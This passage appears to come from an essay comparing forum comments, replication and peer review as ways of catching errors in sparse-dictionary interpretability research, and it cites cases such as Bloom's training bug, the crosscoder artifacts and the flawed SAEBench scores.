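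Readers, other researchers or the original authors found the bug in Bloom's code, the crosscoder artifacts and the faults in SAEBench's scores. Conference reviewers had no chance to find the first two, because Bloom published on a forum and Anthropic on its own site. SAEBench did go through review at ICML, about ten months before Chanin advised researchers to stop using two of its scores. Chanin had to train dozens of dictionaries to discover the problem, which nobody could expect of a reviewer with several papers to read.

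Reviewers could have caught some mistakes. For example, Arad and colleagues calculated a percentage from the wrong baseline in their EMNLP paper. A reader can find this error by recalculating the percentage from the paper's own table.

Reviewers of the paper by Gao and colleagues had to rely heavily on what the team disclosed because, like other outsiders, they could not rerun the GPT-4 experiments. The published version does give details that a careful reader needs. The team used passages of only 64 tokens, half the length that caused trouble for users of Bloom's dictionaries. They also note in a footnote that some results come from only one of the two model families, GPT-2 small or GPT-4, and might not apply to the other.

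Someone who reads only conference papers will find the crosscoder correction by Minder and colleagues, which NeurIPS published in 2025, but not Anthropic's original claim or Kissane's replication.

Peer review may have improved all of these papers, but its effect is hard to isolate. Cunningham's paper, for example, was public for months before ICLR published it, so readers or reviewers could have prompted any changes made in that time. To credit a reviewer with an important test, one would have to find the request in the reviews and check that the authors had not already planned the test and that no reader had suggested it first.

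### Comments, replications and reviews compared

The table compares the three channels as they have worked for interpretability research.

| | Forum comments | Replication | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | hours to weeks | days to many months | usually 5 to 15 months from first appearance to publication |
| Expertise | often high, but depends on who reads the post | high, since the method has to work | uneven, since chairs assign reviewers from a large pool |
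| Independence | low where everyone knows each other | depends on how much of the original method it keeps | rules on conflicts of interest, partial anonymity |
| Access to code | whatever the authors released | useful, but new code can reveal more | optional, and nobody has to run it |
| Permanence | posts can change, vanish or be hard to find | depends on where it appears | permanent paper, but corrections seldom attached |
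| Incentive to report failure | some reputation among regular readers | little formal credit | reviewers can criticize anonymously but gain little from extra work |

In a small field, the people best qualified to review a paper often have ties to whoever wrote it. NeurIPS does not let people review papers by their advisors, their students or anyone they have written a research article with in the past three years. Nanda has supervised or co-written so much of the work on sparse dictionaries that this rule excludes many of the people who know the methods best. Forums have no such rule, so a comment there is more likely to come from an expert, but also from a friend or a rival.

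Reviewers need code to catch some problems but not others. Bloom's misplaced exponential was visible only in the training code, but a conference reviewer could have used the published losses alone to question Bloom's claim that reconstruction was pretty good.

None of the channels gives people much reason to report a failure. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* points out that overturning a finding takes far more evidence than publishing a new one. NeurIPS now accepts papers whose main contribution is a negative result, but it tells authors to expect a high bar. Schaeffer's team describes a researcher who found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned competitor. The researcher explained this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, because the field would not have valued one.
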